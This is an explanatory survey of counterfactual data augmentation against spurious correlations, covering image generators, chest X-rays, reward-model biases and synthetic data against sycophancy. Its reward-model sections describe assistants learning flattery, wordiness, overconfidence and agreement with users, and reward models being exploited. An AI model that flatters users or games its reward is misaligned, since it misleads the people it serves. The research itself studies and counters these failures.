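Fine-tuning a generator on the biased dataset makes its images look more like the real ones, but it can also teach the generator the correlation that the new images are supposed to break. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (Sakurai and Yamanishi, 2026) proposes a way to fix this without retraining the generator from scratch.

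During training, a diffusion model receives an example with added noise ε, along with its label and attributes, and learns to predict ε. As in a classifier, rare combinations count for little in the average error. The obvious correction is again reweighting, here by

w = P(label) / P(label | attribute)

which makes label and attribute independent in the weighted data. On Waterbirds, this would give a waterbird on land a weight of about 14.7 and a landbird on land about 0.8.

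Instead of training a new model with these weights, Sakurai and Yamanishi start from an existing one. If it predicts noise e, they fine-tune a copy to predict

e + ηw(ε − e)

where η sets the size of the correction. They call this "pseudo-doubly robust" because it tolerates either of two errors. If the old model is already accurate, ε − e averages to zero and a wrong weight does no harm. If the old model is inaccurate but the weights are right, the correction still points in the right direction.

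Their guarantee that the error will fall requires ηw to be below 2, so with η = 1 they cap the weights at 1.9. The cap would remove most of the extra weight from waterbirds on land. In their theory, if a network could fit the new target perfectly, the squared error would be multiplied by (1 − ηw)², so a weight of 1 would remove the error and a weight of 1.9 would leave 81% of it. Larger weights for rare groups can therefore help only because real networks fit imperfectly.

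Accurate weights helped on a difficult artificial dataset. For rare combinations, the median distance between generated and true data fell from 4.79 to 3.66, about the same as for a model trained with weights from the start (3.77). Random weights gave a much smaller improvement.

The results for classifiers are mixed. When a classifier was trained on law-school records to predict who would pass the bar exam, its false positive rate differed by 51.1 points between white and non-white students. Adding synthetic examples reduced the gap to 43.7 points, but repeating misclassified examples reduced it to 30.5, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy. In toxic-comment detection, synthetic examples reduced the gap between comments that mentioned Black people and those that did not from 8.2 points to 4.6, while repetition widened it to 11.9. These results come from single runs on tables and text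 embeddings, and Sakurai and Yamanishi have not yet tested the correction on images.

### Chest X-rays from the other side

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) compared edited images with simpler remedies, using training sets of equal size. The task was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam, which passes from back to front when a patient stands and often from front to back when they lie down. The researchers selected images so that beam direction predicted the diagnosis. In the most biased training set, 81.0% of back-to-front images showed effusion, compared with 0.6% of front-to-back images.

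The image generator RadCF compresses a chest X-ray and converts it into noise, using the X-ray's recorded direction and the patient's sex, age and effusion status. It then reverses the process with only the direction changed. The noise retains details of the individual patient, so the result should show the same chest X-rayed from the other side.

The researchers doubled the training set in three ways: by adding these edited copies, by repeating images from the rare groups (upsampling), or by ordinary augmentation such as cropping and rotation. They then changed the direction of each test image and counted how often the classifier's prediction changed. They also measured the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with effusion above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is chance. These are the results at the strongest bias:

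| Training data | Predictions changed | AUC, real images | AUC, edited images | AUC gap between directions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untreated | 59.3% | 0.703 | 0.531 | 0.084 |
| Upsampling | 46.8% | 0.734 | 0.581 | 0.030 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 65.5% | 0.714 | 0.528 | 0.036 |
| Edited copies | 11.5% | 0.712 | 0.683 | 0.071 |

Edited copies brought the rate of changed predictions close to 7.0%, the rate for a classifier trained without the added bias. Ordinary augmentation didn't help, which makes sense because a cropped or rotated X-ray still shows the direction of the beam.

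On real images, however, edited copies barely improved the AUC. Upsampling did better in the last column, which also uses only real images, although the figures vary considerably between runs. The main advantage of the edited copies is therefore on images that a generator has altered.

If the same generator had produced both the training copies and the test images, a classifier could have scored well by learning how that generator's edits look, while still using beam direction in real X-rays. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers therefore used two versions of RadCF. The training version kept the original image compressor and adapted only the part that converts between images and noise, while the testing version adapted both. But according to the main text, the testing version also produced the training copies, which would defeat the purpose. Even if the appendix is right, the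 two versions share a design and may leave similar traces. Real X-rays of the same patients from both directions would be a more independent test.

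## Does counterfactual augmentation make reward models and assistants less biased?

A reward model is a network that scores an assistant's answers. It learns from preference pairs, in which a person or another model has chosen the better of two answers to the same question. Developers then train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers. If the chosen answer is usually the longer of the two, the reward model can use length as a shortcut, and the assistant will learn to be wordy.

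A minority example here is a pair in which the shortcut favours the rejected answer. Researchers create such pairs by rewriting rejected answers or taking answers from other questions. They also add ties, pairs of equally good answers, which work much like attribute swaps.

### From a biased score to a biased assistant

Most reward models give each question x and answer y a score r(x, y). The standard Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into the probability that answer A beats answer B:

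P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training raises this probability for the chosen answers through any feature that helps, which could include length or formatting. In the 700,000 pairs used in *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the chosen answer was the longer one about 60% of the time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a sample of training data, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that reward models give an otherwise identical answer a higher score if it states more confidence, and that people tend to choose answers that match their own beliefs. These cues are not always irrelevant. A longer answer often contains more information, so the right weight for length may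 be small but not zero.

A small bias in the reward model's score can have a large effect on the assistant. The usual training objective rewards high scores and penalises departures from the original assistant, with the strength of the penalty set by β. The optimal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If β is 0.1 and flattery adds 0.5 to the score, the odds of a flattering answer over an equally good plain one rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148.

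### One preference pair by hand

Suppose a user asks about the benefits of exercise, and a simple reward model scores the answer on two features. The core feature q is 1 if the answer names specific benefits, and the shortcut s is 1 if the answer flatters the user. The model has learned to compute the score as 0.5q + 1.0s.

| Answer | q | s | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: It lowers blood pressure and strengthens muscles. | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
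| B: It is good for you. | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| B+: What a brilliant question! It is good for you. | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| A+: What a brilliant question! It lowers blood pressure and strengthens muscles. | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The model gives the pair "A beats B" in the original data a probability of σ(0.5) = 0.62. Neither answer flatters, so this pair can't correct the weight on flattery. The minority example "A beats B+" can correct it, because the model gives that example a probability of only σ(−0.5) = 0.38. One gradient descent step of size 0.5 changes both weights by 0.31. The weight on q rises to 0.81, the weight on s falls to 0.69, and the probability of "A beats B+" rises to 0.53.

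The tie between A and A+ has a different loss, where m is the difference between the two scores:

−½ [ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)]

This loss is lowest when the scores are equal. Here m is 1, and the same step from the original weights lowers the weight on flattery to 0.88 and leaves the weight on q unchanged. The tie has a smaller effect than the pair "A beats B+", and it has no effect once the weight on flattery reaches zero. The pair would keep lowering the weight past zero, because a negative weight reduces its loss further. Minority pairs alone can therefore make a model penalize a cue it used to reward.

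### Adding flaws to rejected answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models for five biases: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each bias, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate it, and three people compared each exaggerated answer with a plain one. The plain answers had also been rewritten, so signs of rewriting couldn't distinguish the two. On average, four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of these pairs.

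To correct the models, the researchers looked for training pairs in which neither answer had a given bias, then used GPT-4o to add the bias to the rejected answer. After the models were fine-tuned on these pairs and some ordinary ones, average disagreement fell to 32.5%, while accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

The average combines improvements on three biases with worse results on two. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The original models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and agreement less often, so the new pairs overcorrected them. With only 100 questions per bias, increases of four or five points are uncertain. The human majority may also be the wrong standard for sycophancy, since people often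 like to be flattered.

Another weakness of these training pairs is that only the rejected answers are GPT-4o's rewrites, so the model could learn to use traces of the generator as a shortcut, as with synthetic images. This shortcut would not help on the test, where both answers are rewrites, so it probably doesn't explain the improvements. It could still affect how the model scores ordinary answers.

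Later methods check the language model's rewrites or avoid using them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has a judge model compare each rewritten answer with the chosen one, and keeps the pair only if the chosen answer is still better and the bias appears in the rewrite but not in the chosen answer. *DynaCF* (2026) makes its edits with fixed rules instead of a language model, and uses these edits to decide how to weight each original pair.

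### Borrowing answers from other questions

To train their robust reward model (RRM), Liu and colleagues make new pairs from existing answers, without needing a list of biases. For each question, they borrow the chosen and rejected answers from two other randomly selected questions. With the question's own two answers, this makes six answers and 14 new pairs. Eight of these pair one of the question's own answers with a borrowed one, and the question's own answer is labeled the winner. The other six pair two borrowed answers and are labeled ties.

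The eight pairs dilute the length shortcut because on-topic and off-topic answers have the same distribution of lengths, so the longer answer should win half of these pairs. If the longer answer wins 60% of the original pairs, adding eight new pairs for each original lowers its overall win rate to about 51%. The same argument applies to any other cue that does not depend on the question, including cues nobody has noticed.

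Many of these pairs are too easy to be useful, so the researchers ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2, with ties labeled 0.5. The final training set had 2.4 million pairs.

RRM raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on difficult chat comparisons rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The fall may be because learning to recognise an off-topic answer gives a model no practice in finding a mistake in a proof, though Liu and colleagues suggest only that shortcut cues affect maths and coding less.

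The effect on assistants was larger. In one test, an assistant wrote 64 answers to each question and the reward model picked the best. With RRM, the average length of the selected answers fell from 2,992 to 1,770 characters, and their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. When an assistant was trained on its own best- and worst-scoring answers, scoring them with RRM instead of the ordinary model raised the adjusted win rate from 33.5% to 52.5%. Without the ties, the rate was still 51.7%, so the on-topic pairs account for nearly all of the improvement. RRM also trained on over three times as many pairs as the ordinary model, and no comparison trained a model on that many ordinary pairs. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the approach effective.

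### Editing quality directly

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that also edits the core features. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the attributes that make an answer to a given question good, such as factual accuracy. It then improves a poor answer or worsens a good one on a single attribute, and Crome labels the better version as preferred.

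Editing an answer to improve it can also change a feature that the reward model uses as a shortcut. A clearer explanation may be longer, for example, so training on the edited pairs could strengthen the model's preference for length. To counter this, Crome also pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Language models are imperfect at rewriting an answer's style without changing its content, and this method doesn't require them to do so.

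The researchers trained models on a smaller dataset than Liu and colleagues had used. These are RewardBench accuracies for a model based on Gemma 2 9B:

| Category | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Difficult chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |

RRM's average gain here was 1.3 points, compared with 3.5 in the original experiment. It improved accuracy on reasoning and reduced it on safety, the reverse of the earlier result, so its effect on particular categories seems to depend on the data. Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat in three of the six combinations of base model and scoring method.

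Crome may have improved more by judging quality better than by relying less on shortcuts. On reWordBench, which rephrases answers or adds irrelevant text without changing their meaning, it beat RRM on most kinds of change. But its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, only slightly less than RRM's drop of 21.5%. The edits also pass on some of Gemini's knowledge of what makes an answer good. Replacing Gemini with an open model, Gemma 3 27B, reduced Crome's advantage over RRM to 2.6 points on RewardBench.

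Ties mattered more for Crome than for RRM, and every version with ties did better than the version with only quality edits. This makes sense if the edits introduce differences in length or style that the ties offset, whereas RRM's on-topic pairs are already balanced.

### Which ties are worth adding?

Collecting more ordinary preference data does not remove a shortcut, because new pairs from the same source have the same correlation. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, analyse this for direct preference optimisation, which trains an assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The assistant's own probabilities imply a score for each answer. If a tie's two answers differ only in their shortcut features, by an amount d, the gradient of its loss is

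(β/2) tanh(m/2) d

where m is again the difference between the scores. When m is zero the tie teaches nothing, and when m is large it pushes hard against the shortcut. The researchers therefore select the ties with the largest differences, which requires running the model on them but no extra training. RRM's filter applies a similar rule, since it keeps a tie only if the ordinary model gives one answer a probability of at least 0.7.

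In one experiment, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 recommended hotels. Features such as the age of the building predicted the better hotel in training and the worse one in the test. The model reached 92.1% accuracy with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In a second task, where the shortcut was the number of emojis, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. In both tasks a program could change the shortcut precisely, which is much harder with flattery or a confident tone.

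### When another shortcut takes over

Reducing one bias may make an assistant exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues showed this with a length penalty, not with augmented data. As they increased the penalty, a small Llama model's average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so the damage would not have been visible from that test alone. Without the penalty, training on the same reward model caused no such decline.

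One plausible reason is that expressing doubt makes an answer longer, so a length penalty also discourages it. Length is related to sycophancy too. When eight models answered people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, the length penalty did not measurably increase sycophancy.

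Augmentation could likewise replace one bias with another, and the usual tests would not detect it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another, because the outcome also depends on which answers the assistant tends to write. They recommend training an assistant on the corrected reward model and measuring its length, confidence and sycophancy together. None of the 30 published remedies they surveyed, including data-based ones, had been tested for confidence in this way. RRM's shorter answers and higher win rates are good evidence of a better assistant, but they don't show whether it also became more confident or more agreeable.

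Even the targeted bias can return on different data. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a correction meant to remove one reward model's length bias increased the correlation between score and length from 0.37 to 0.44 on a new benchmark. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 13 ways of exploiting a score and found some severe failures. In those tests, editing the vector that produces the final score worked better than fine-tuning.

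### Synthetic data against sycophancy

Sycophancy can also be treated in the assistant itself. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. A template then added an invented professor who agreed or disagreed with the claim. The correct response depends only on the claim:

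| Claim | Professor agrees | Professor disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| True | Agree | Agree (minority) |
| False | Disagree (minority) | Disagree |

If the four combinations are equally common, agreeing with the professor gives the correct answer only half the time. Wei and colleagues removed claims that the model got wrong when no opinion was present, because a model that can't tell whether a claim is true would see no pattern in the correct responses and might learn to guess.

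"Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models" describes fine-tuning four versions of Flan-PaLM, a Google language model, for 1,000 steps. On questions without a correct answer, such as political ones, the models then matched the user's view 4.7 to 10.0 percentage points less often. Before fine-tuning, the models also usually agreed with false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, if the user did. Afterwards, the three larger models rejected the sums almost every time, although the training data contained no arithmetic.

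The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, instead agreed with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suspect it was too small to judge the claims. Alternatively, it may have learned a new shortcut. In their examples, true claims contain "is" and false ones contain "is not". If all the claims follow this pattern, a model can get them right by looking for "not". It would then agree with every sum, because none contains that word.

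Later results with the same approach vary with the difficulty of the task. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), the approach reduced sycophancy in SmolLM, a small open model, from 24% to 1% on 100 questions of the kind used in training. In *BrokenMath* (2025), where the task is to prove subtly false theorems, fine-tuning Qwen3 4B on about 13,000 problems reduced sycophancy only from 55.6% to 51.0%. The model detected false premises more often but frequently failed to work out the correct theorem. Synthetic data can teach a model to favour its own judgement over the user's, but this helps little when its judgement is poor.

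The source of the data also matters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a sycophantic model can pass on sycophancy through preference data that has nothing to do with it, so checking the text of synthetic examples would not reveal the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recommends also auditing and reweighting the original preference data, and adding safeguards for assistants that remember personal details about their users.

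### Users who are right

Wei and colleagues did not test whether their models still agreed with correct sums, so a model that rejected every sum would have scored perfectly. They had tried to include correct sums, but the models could not reliably recognise them as correct even when the prompt did not include a user's opinion.

The omission matters because real users are right more often than chance. Suppose a model gives a claim a 60% probability of being true, and a user who is right 80% of the time rejects it. If their errors are independent, the probability falls to 27%, and the model should change its answer. A model trained on data in which users' opinions carry no information learns to keep its answer instead.

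Consistency training has the same problem. It uses pairs of prompts that differ only in a hint from the user. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), for instance, takes multiple-choice questions, adds a user's stated preference for a wrong answer, and trains the model to respond as it does without the hint. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of the method on two models, using 1,213 training questions in which about 80% of the hints were wrong. All four made the models follow wrong hints less often. But correct hints lost about as much influence, even on questions that the models got wrong without help.

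The improvement also depended on where the hint appeared. Every training hint came before the question, and when test hints did too, each method removed at least 80% of the influence of wrong hints. When the hint came after the answer options, two of the methods removed only 14% to 28%. The text fine-tuning version, the closest to Wei and colleagues' approach, made Llama 3.1 8B slightly more likely to follow a wrong hint at the very end of the prompt. Varying the hint's position during training changes where the method works, so these failures are partly due to training on only one position. The models' reduced use of correct hints is harder to fix. When Gupta and colleagues changed the training answers to reflect whether the hint was right, the models mostly became less resistant to wrong hints.

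## What goes wrong when the edits are incomplete or imprecise?

A perfect label-flipping edit changes every core feature of an example and nothing else. In practice, editors usually stop as soon as the label has changed, which leaves some core features unchanged. The edits may also follow a pattern that a model can use as a shortcut. Either fault can make augmentation worse than no augmentation.

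### Editing only some of the core features

The linear model of Joshi and He shows how much an edit has to cover. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has core features x_r and shortcut features x_s:

x_r = yμ_r + noise, x_s = yμ_s + noise

The vectors μ_r and μ_s are the average features of a positive example. If both have length 1 and all the noise is independent with variance 1, the shortcut is as informative as the core features. Least-squares regression finds the weights w that solve Cov(x, x)w = Cov(x, y). Let μ be the vector that joins μ_r and μ_s. Then Cov(x, y) = μ and Cov(x, x) = I + μμᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, so

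w = μ / (1 + ‖μ‖²)

The squared length ‖μ‖² is 2, which gives weights of μ_r/3 on the core features and μ_s/3 on the shortcut.

A complete edit moves the core features by −2yμ_r, which removes the shortcut from μ in the combined data. The weights become μ_r/2 on the core features and zero on the shortcut, the same weights that regression on the core features alone would give.

Suppose the edit moves only some of the core features. Let μ₁ be the average of the edited part and μ₂ that of the unedited part, with ‖μ₁‖² = a and ‖μ₂‖² = 1 − a. The unedited part now occurs equally with both labels, just as the shortcut does, so the regression weights are μ₁/(1 + a) on the edited part and zero on everything else.

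Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference between a model's output and that of the complete-edit model, on test data where the shortcut is pure noise. Without augmentation, the weights are off by μ_r/6 and μ_s/3. Noise in the core features contributes 1/36 to the error, noise in the shortcut 1/9, and the core averages another 1/36, for a total of 1/6. With incomplete edits, the noise contributes

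a(1 − a)² / (4(1 + a)²) + (1 − a)/4

and the averages contribute (1 − a)² / (4(1 + a)²). The sum simplifies to

(1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

The table shows this error for several values of a, along with the share of test examples that each model would classify correctly.

| Training data | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| No edits | 0.17 | 76.0% |
| Edits, a = 0.25 | 0.30 | 69.1% |
| Edits, a = 0.5 | 0.17 | 76.0% |
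| Edits, a = 0.75 | 0.07 | 80.7% |
| Complete edits, a = 1 | 0.00 | 84.1% |

Incomplete edits therefore do harm when a is below 0.5. The paper's Proposition 1 instead puts the threshold at (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767, because Appendix A mistakenly sets the average product of the edited and unedited core features to zero. Both features depend on the label, so the average is actually μ₂μ₁ᵀ. The published formula for the error is 1/2 + a/(1 + a) − a, which gives 0.45 at a = 0.25. Restoring the missing product changes the last term from a to 2a/(1 + a) and gives 0.30. Joshi and He's conclusion still holds, but in this model edits that cover between half and three quarters of the core signal help, whereas Proposition 1 implies that they do harm.

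Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, analyse nearly the same model using Fisher's linear discriminant instead. They call the loss of unedited core features "myopia" and compare the direction of each classifier's weights with the ideal direction. With the values used here, their formulas also cross at a = 0.5. They suggest that edits work better for sentiment than for inference because a review has fewer core features, so an edit is more likely to cover most of them.

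The crossing point also depends on the test data. If the shortcut pointed to the wrong label in deployment, the model trained without edits would be right only half the time, because its two sets of weights would cancel out. The model with a = 0.25 would be right 69.1% of the time, so incomplete edits can be worthwhile when the shortcut is likely to fail badly.

### Training on one type of edit and testing on another

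Joshi and He looked for this effect in real data by using simple rules to sort the hand-made edits of SNLI pairs by type. Of these edits, 2,760 replace a phrase, 1,568 replace a few words ("swimming" to "running"), 1,462 only insert words and 562 only delete them. Just 344 change a number or quantifier, and 200 change a negation.

They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on edits of each type. The baseline was 1,400 unedited pairs. These are the average accuracies over five runs:

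| Test edits | Unedited data | Word replacements | Insertions | Phrase replacements |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Word replacement | 75.2 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 77.1 |
| Insertion | 74.9 | 68.6 | 79.3 | 76.4 |
| Phrase replacement | 76.8 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 75.3 |
| Quantifier | 74.4 | 69.9 | 66.3 | 71.3 |
| Negation | 69.3 | 66.0 | 55.0 | 66.8 |
| Deletion | 65.8 | 61.8 | 69.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4.4 points but lowered it on word replacements by 7.3 points. The largest drop was on negations, although that test has only 80 examples. Training on phrase replacements transferred better, probably because the category is broad and overlaps with the others.

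A second experiment in the paper's appendix weakens the result. When Joshi and He averaged over five samples of training pairs, word replacements and phrase replacements both beat unedited data on all six tests. Only insertions still did harm, lowering the score on negations from 66.8% with unedited data to 57.8%. When edits made up only 10% of a larger training set of 7,000 pairs, no type of edit lowered any score by more than 1.5 points.

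Results were also mixed on BoolQ, the set of yes/no questions. Swapping 683 of the 9,427 training questions for word-replacement edits raised accuracy on every type of edit, and accuracy on quantifier edits rose from 61.0% to 70.8%. Negation edits raised accuracy on negations from 62.6% to 72.9%, but lowered it by two to three points on word and phrase replacements. How well training on one type of edit transfers to others appears to depend on the task as well as the type of edit.

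The advantage of edited data can fade as the dataset grows if workers stop finding new core features to edit. Joshi and He found that, on MNLI, models trained on edited SNLI pairs beat models trained on the same number of unedited pairs only below about 2,000 training examples. Beyond that, unedited examples kept adding new features, while the edits seemed to repeat old ones. For BoolQ, edited and unedited questions were about equally useful at 1,000 examples, and adding more edited questions lowered accuracy on another reading test.

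Edits also helped less for a model with more pretraining. Training on edited rather than unedited SNLI pairs raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. A stronger model may already learn the relevant features from the few ordinary examples that contain them, so it gains less from the edits. However, Fan and colleagues used the same hand-edited data, also tested on MNLI, and found that edited data generally led to better results than an equal amount of unedited data for both models. RoBERTa's drop in accuracy may therefore depend on the training settings or the sample.

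Fan and colleagues also found sentences that seem to show what the edits leave out. One review calls a film "predictable" but adds that it "jumps through the expected hoops with style". RoBERTa trained on original reviews gave this a 99% probability of being positive, whereas RoBERTa trained on edited reviews narrowly classified it as negative. Editors mostly replace emotional words and seldom change sentence structure. In the linear model, that structure would be an unedited core feature, and a model trained on the edits would learn to neglect it.

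### Edits that create or strengthen shortcuts

An edit can also move the shortcut by accident. If an otherwise complete edit in the linear model shifts the shortcut a fraction k of the way towards the average of the opposite class, the covariance between shortcut and label in the combined data is k times its value in the originals. With k = 0, the covariance disappears. With k = 1, the copies have the same bias as the originals, and any larger value makes the bias worse.

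For negation in the hand-edited SNLI data, k seems to be above 1. Contradiction was already the most common label for hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't", and Joshi and He found that the edits increased its share. They tested models on MNLI pairs that have a negation in the hypothesis but are not contradictions. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on unedited pairs and 55.7% after training on edited ones. On the "and false is not true" test that Huang and colleagues had used, accuracy was 57.5% with unedited pairs and 49.6% with edited ones.

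Word overlap followed the same pattern. Among pairs where the premise contains over 90% of the hypothesis's words, the edits raised the share of entailments. The effect on behaviour is hard to measure because models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on the non-entailing pairs in HANS, which left little room for accuracy to fall.

Feder and colleagues point out that if editors are forbidden to use negation, they can find another easy pattern, which a model can learn instead. Even good edits can have side effects. An image generator can leave visual traces, and a clearer answer can be longer. Srivastava and colleagues use ties to offset the extra length.

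Editing one prominent feature can also make a model rely on it too much. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, studied classifiers that detect sexism and hate speech. Changing a gendered word is an easy way to make a sexist post harmless, but a model trained on such edits may learn that the word itself makes a post sexist. On posts that all contained gendered words, augmentation raised BERT's false positive rate from 16% to 37% and reduced the share of sexist posts it missed from 64% to 33%. The classifier improved overall, but the harmless posts it flags in use could include women's reports of harassment.

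The effect was not universal. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech detectors, augmentation lowered BERT's false positive rate from 24% to 8%. Editing only identity words produced more false positives there than a mixture of edits that included general changes such as added negation, and the mixture did not lower the overall score.

### Gaps in word lists

An incomplete attribute swap does less damage than an incomplete label-flipping edit. If a swap misses some of the words that reveal the attribute, the model can still use them as a shortcut, but it does not learn to ignore any core features. In the linear model, swapping half of the shortcut signal raises accuracy from 76.0% to 79.3%, and a complete swap raises it to 84.1%.

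Ambiguous words often cause gaps. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, note that earlier word lists left out "black" and "white" because they often describe colours. A program using such a list would not swap these words even when they describe people, so any stereotypes attached to them would stay in the data. Pronouns also cause errors. For a sentence in which a woman bends over "to kiss her friends cheek", one rule-based tool produced "him friends cheek" and another changed nothing.

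Qian and colleagues collected 98,583 passages in which crowd workers had changed a person's gender, race or age, and trained a language model to make such changes. The model handled the pronouns in this sentence correctly and matched human rewrites more closely than the two tools did. They then used it to rewrite text and pretrained a version of RoBERTa on the result.

The results for age suggest that the rewriting still has incomplete coverage. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model gives the more stereotypical of two sentences a higher probability, where 50% would mean no bias. With 16 gigabytes of training text, rewriting changed this rate from 52.3% to 51.9% for gender but from 50.6% to 63.2% for age. Qian and colleagues suggest that age is difficult because people express it in so many ways, including "I was born 25 years ago". With 160 gigabytes, however, rewriting reduced the age figure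 from 66.7% to 63.2%, so it did not consistently make measured age bias worse.

### Guessing the context

Even a careful editor may not know what else to change when editing an attribute. Feder and colleagues give the example of turning American English into British English, where "colors" should become "colours" but "Congress" may or may not need to become "Parliament". That depends on whether the writer's country affects only spelling or also subject matter, which instructions to editors rarely specify.

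Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, analyse "context-guessing machines", their term for human or automated editors that settle on the most likely explanation of a text and ignore the alternatives. In their example, a model predicts whether a product review is helpful, and the shortcut is whether the reviewer liked the product. Nine in ten reviewers write in a tone that matches their opinion. The rest are sarcastic, and use a positive tone for products they dislike and a neutral tone for products they like.

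An editor given a positive review assumes the reviewer is sincere and writes a negative version. If the reviewer was being sarcastic, the correct counterfactual would have had a neutral tone. A model trained on these edits learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike, but it may respond differently to neutral ones.

In this example, the gap matters only if the training data contain no neutral reviews. Only sarcastic reviewers write neutral reviews, so an editor who saw one would identify its author correctly and write a positive version, which would close the gap. Mouli and colleagues prove that guessing can fail in other cases. They recommend giving editors several plausible contexts for each text, for instance by sampling contexts according to how likely they are.

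### Edits that leave a hidden cause in place

A core feature and a shortcut are often correlated because they share a common cause, called a confounder. *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) examines which edits remove the confounder's influence. In one of the paper's datasets, 95% of the training images show each handwritten digit in its own colour on its own background colour, such as a white 1 on green. In the test images, the colours are unrelated to the digits.

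CutMix, a popular augmentation method, pastes patches of some images into others. Each patch keeps its original combination of shape, digit colour and background, so these features stay correlated. Accuracy was 50.1% with ordinary training and 32.0% with CutMix.

Reddy and colleagues prove that choosing either the digit or its colours independently of the other breaks the link between them in the generated images. In their experiments, though, accuracy varied widely across the four generators they used to change the digit alone, from 41.0% with a GAN to 73.8% with a diffusion model. Repeating the training images that had unusual colours gave 57.4%, better than three of the four generators.

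The researchers trained their generators on the small part of the data without the usual combinations, to avoid passing the correlation on to them. Their proof covers only the generated images. Adding independently generated images to the originals weakens the correlation but does not remove it. If the training set contained equal numbers of each, about half the digits would still have their usual colours, compared with about one in ten if digit and colour were unrelated.

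### Making the edits more varied

Joshi and He recommend more diverse edits, for instance by using a method like Polyjuice to fill blanks in different parts of a sentence. To test this, they increased the number of edit types from one to six while keeping the training set at 1,400 pairs. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they added types. But they began with insertions alone, the type that had transferred worst, so replacing some insertions with almost any other type might have helped.

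*CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) offers stronger evidence. For each example, its program searches millions of texts for similar ones that probably have a different label. GPT-3 then edits the example using important words from those texts. Without these words, GPT-3 changed "My taxes are $135" to "My taxes are not $135". With them, it wrote "My taxes are probably over $135". The share of edits to inference examples that changed a negation fell from about 15% to 7%.

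The researchers added about 9,500 new pairs to MNLI, around 3% of its size, and trained DeBERTa on the result. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at about 88%, but accuracy on HANS depended on the source of the new pairs:

| Added pairs | HANS accuracy |
|---|---:|
| None | 68.2 |
| GPT-3 edits without retrieved words | 64.4 |
| GPT-3 edits with words from a keyword search | 60.5 |
| GPT-3 edits with words from the trained search (CORE) | 72.6 |
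| New pairs checked by people | 70.9 |

CORE did best even though about 40% of the labels in a sample of 100 of its edits were wrong. The small number of edits presumably limited the damage. The words apparently have to be relevant to the change of label as well as varied, because the keyword search also gave GPT-3 new words and produced the worst result.

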